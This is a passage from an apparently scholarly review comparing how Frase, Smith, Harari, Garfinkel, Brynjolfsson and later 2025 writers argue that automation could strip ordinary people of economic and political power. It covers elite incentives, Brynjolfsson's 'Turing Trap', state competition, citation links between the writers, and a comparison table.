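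One reader thought this was premature because Garfinkel had shown that some trends reverse after two centuries, but not how often. The reader suggested staying closer to even odds until somebody had counted. Garfinkel liked the idea of a database of historical trends, but replied that historians may overlook short-lived trends, especially in older periods, which would make trends look more durable than they are.

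Another weakness of the long record is that nearly all those dictatorships ruled farming societies, which an automated society would resemble only in some ways. An automated society would be far richer, for instance, so it could more easily afford redistribution. Garfinkel considers redistribution more threatening in an automated economy partly because it would be simpler and less disruptive, but that would also make it easier for a frightened elite to offer.

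Garfinkel's reasoning also explains why elites would refuse to introduce democracy better than it explains why they would abolish it. An elite that wants to end elections has to win over or overpower judges, officials and voters who are used to them. The history of oil states suggests this is often difficult, although Garfinkel doesn't mention them. He doesn't claim democracy could never return, but his valley implies that it would have little chance while the economy stayed automated.

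### Choosing which machines to build

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, was more hopeful because he thought people could still choose what kind of AI to build. His article *The Turing Trap* (*Daedalus*, 2022) is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. He thought researchers had come to focus too much on machines that imitate people and too little on machines that help people do new things.

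He imagines that the Greek inventor Daedalus had automated every job of his time. People would have had all the clay pots and horse-drawn carts they wanted without working, but no modern medicine or airplanes. Most progress since then came from doing things nobody could do before, and people had to help do them.

The article's political argument is that when a machine imitates workers closely enough to replace them, they lose economic power and then political power, and become dependent on whoever controls the technology. If a machine instead makes workers more useful, its owner still needs them, so they can bargain for a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson also points out that workers take their know-how with them when they leave, but a company that has put that knowledge into a computer can keep it without them.

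In "The Turing Trap" (2022), Brynjolfsson calls replacing workers with AI a trap because the people who would most want to change course lose the power to do so. He blames ordinary incentives, which he thinks favor replacing people too strongly. The United States, for example, taxes labor more heavily than capital, so a company may save money by buying a machine that is no more productive than the worker it replaces. He thinks governments can correct this while workers still have influence. He doesn't say how people would recover their power afterward, and he doesn't compare AI with oil.

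His distinction is hard to apply. Drago and Laine describe an AI system that might let a company's best analyst do the job of ten. The system helps that analyst a great deal, but the company may no longer need the other nine. Whether they find other work depends on how much more analysis customers want at the lower price.

Brynjolfsson also says less about states than Harari or Garfinkel does. In his account, workers lose political influence along with bargaining power, but he doesn't ask whether the government could raise revenue or fight a war without them.

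### What the 2025 writers cite

Drago and Laine's main remedy, AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, is very similar to Brynjolfsson's, but they don't cite him. They credit the general idea of steering technology to an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and cite a 1960 paper by J. C. R. Licklider for the vision of people and computers doing complementary work. They also don't mention Frase, Smith, Harari, or Garfinkel's essay on democracy.

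Kulveit and colleagues cite none of the five writers' works on this subject. They do cite other publications that Brynjolfsson, Harari and Garfinkel wrote with colleagues, such as Brynjolfsson's book with Andrew McAfee about digital business. To explain why states need people, they draw on older scholarship, including Charles Tilly on war and taxes, Margaret Levi on revenue, and Beblawi and Luciani on rentier states. For the economics, they cite Korinek and Stiglitz.

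The one clear link is *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article by Garfinkel, Morgan MacInnes and Allan Dafoe, which both Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine cite. It argues that states can't freely choose how to treat their people, because they have to stay competitive with other states. Suppose a new technology makes two kinds of society possible, one pleasant to live in and one harsh but stronger in war. Everybody might prefer the pleasant one, but once one state adopts the harsh one, its neighbors may have to copy it or risk conquest. People can then end up worse off than before, even though the technology made a better life possible.

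Drago and Laine reproduce this model and retell one of its historical examples. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite had bronze weapons and chariots, and it dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread more widely. Smith had made the same kind of argument about guns. The article supports Drago and Laine's claim about competition between states. Garfinkel's later academic work therefore influenced them, although there is no evidence that his 2021 essay did.

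Missing citations don't prove that the 2025 writers worked out the rest alone. *Homo Deus* sold millions of copies, and people often absorb an idea without remembering where they met it. The idea was also circulating more widely by the time they wrote. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) mentions in passing that AI could undermine democracy by shifting the balance of power and wealth. The most likely explanation is that the 2025 writers drew on some of the same older research as their forerunners and reached similar conclusions largely on their own, but the published record can't confirm this.

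### The six elements

The table applies five of the six elements to each writer. The entries for Frase refer to exterminism.

| | Unnecessary to firms | Unnecessary to states | Political standing depends on being needed | Ordinary incentives suffice | The loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frase | Yes, by assumption | By implication, apart from some guards | Yes, even survival | Partly, the rich also act on purpose | Yes, unless politics prevents it |
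| Smith | Possibly | Yes, as soldiers | Partly, being feared matters too | Mostly | Yes, once drones replace soldiers |
| Harari | Yes, for most people | Yes, as soldiers and workers | Yes, including health care | Yes | Not settled |
| Garfinkel | Yes | Yes, as soldiers and workers | Yes, along with fear of revolt | Yes | Probably, while automation lasts |
| Brynjolfsson | Yes, if AI imitates people | Not discussed | Yes | Yes | Probably, once people are in the trap |

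None of the five based an argument on the remaining element, the comparison with rentier states. They also said very little about governments' dependence on ordinary people's taxes. Smith and Harari explained rights mainly by the need for soldiers and workers, and Garfinkel added the fear of revolt. An oil state doesn't obviously illustrate these explanations, because it may still need soldiers and fear a revolt. It is a natural comparison only when the question is who pays for the government.
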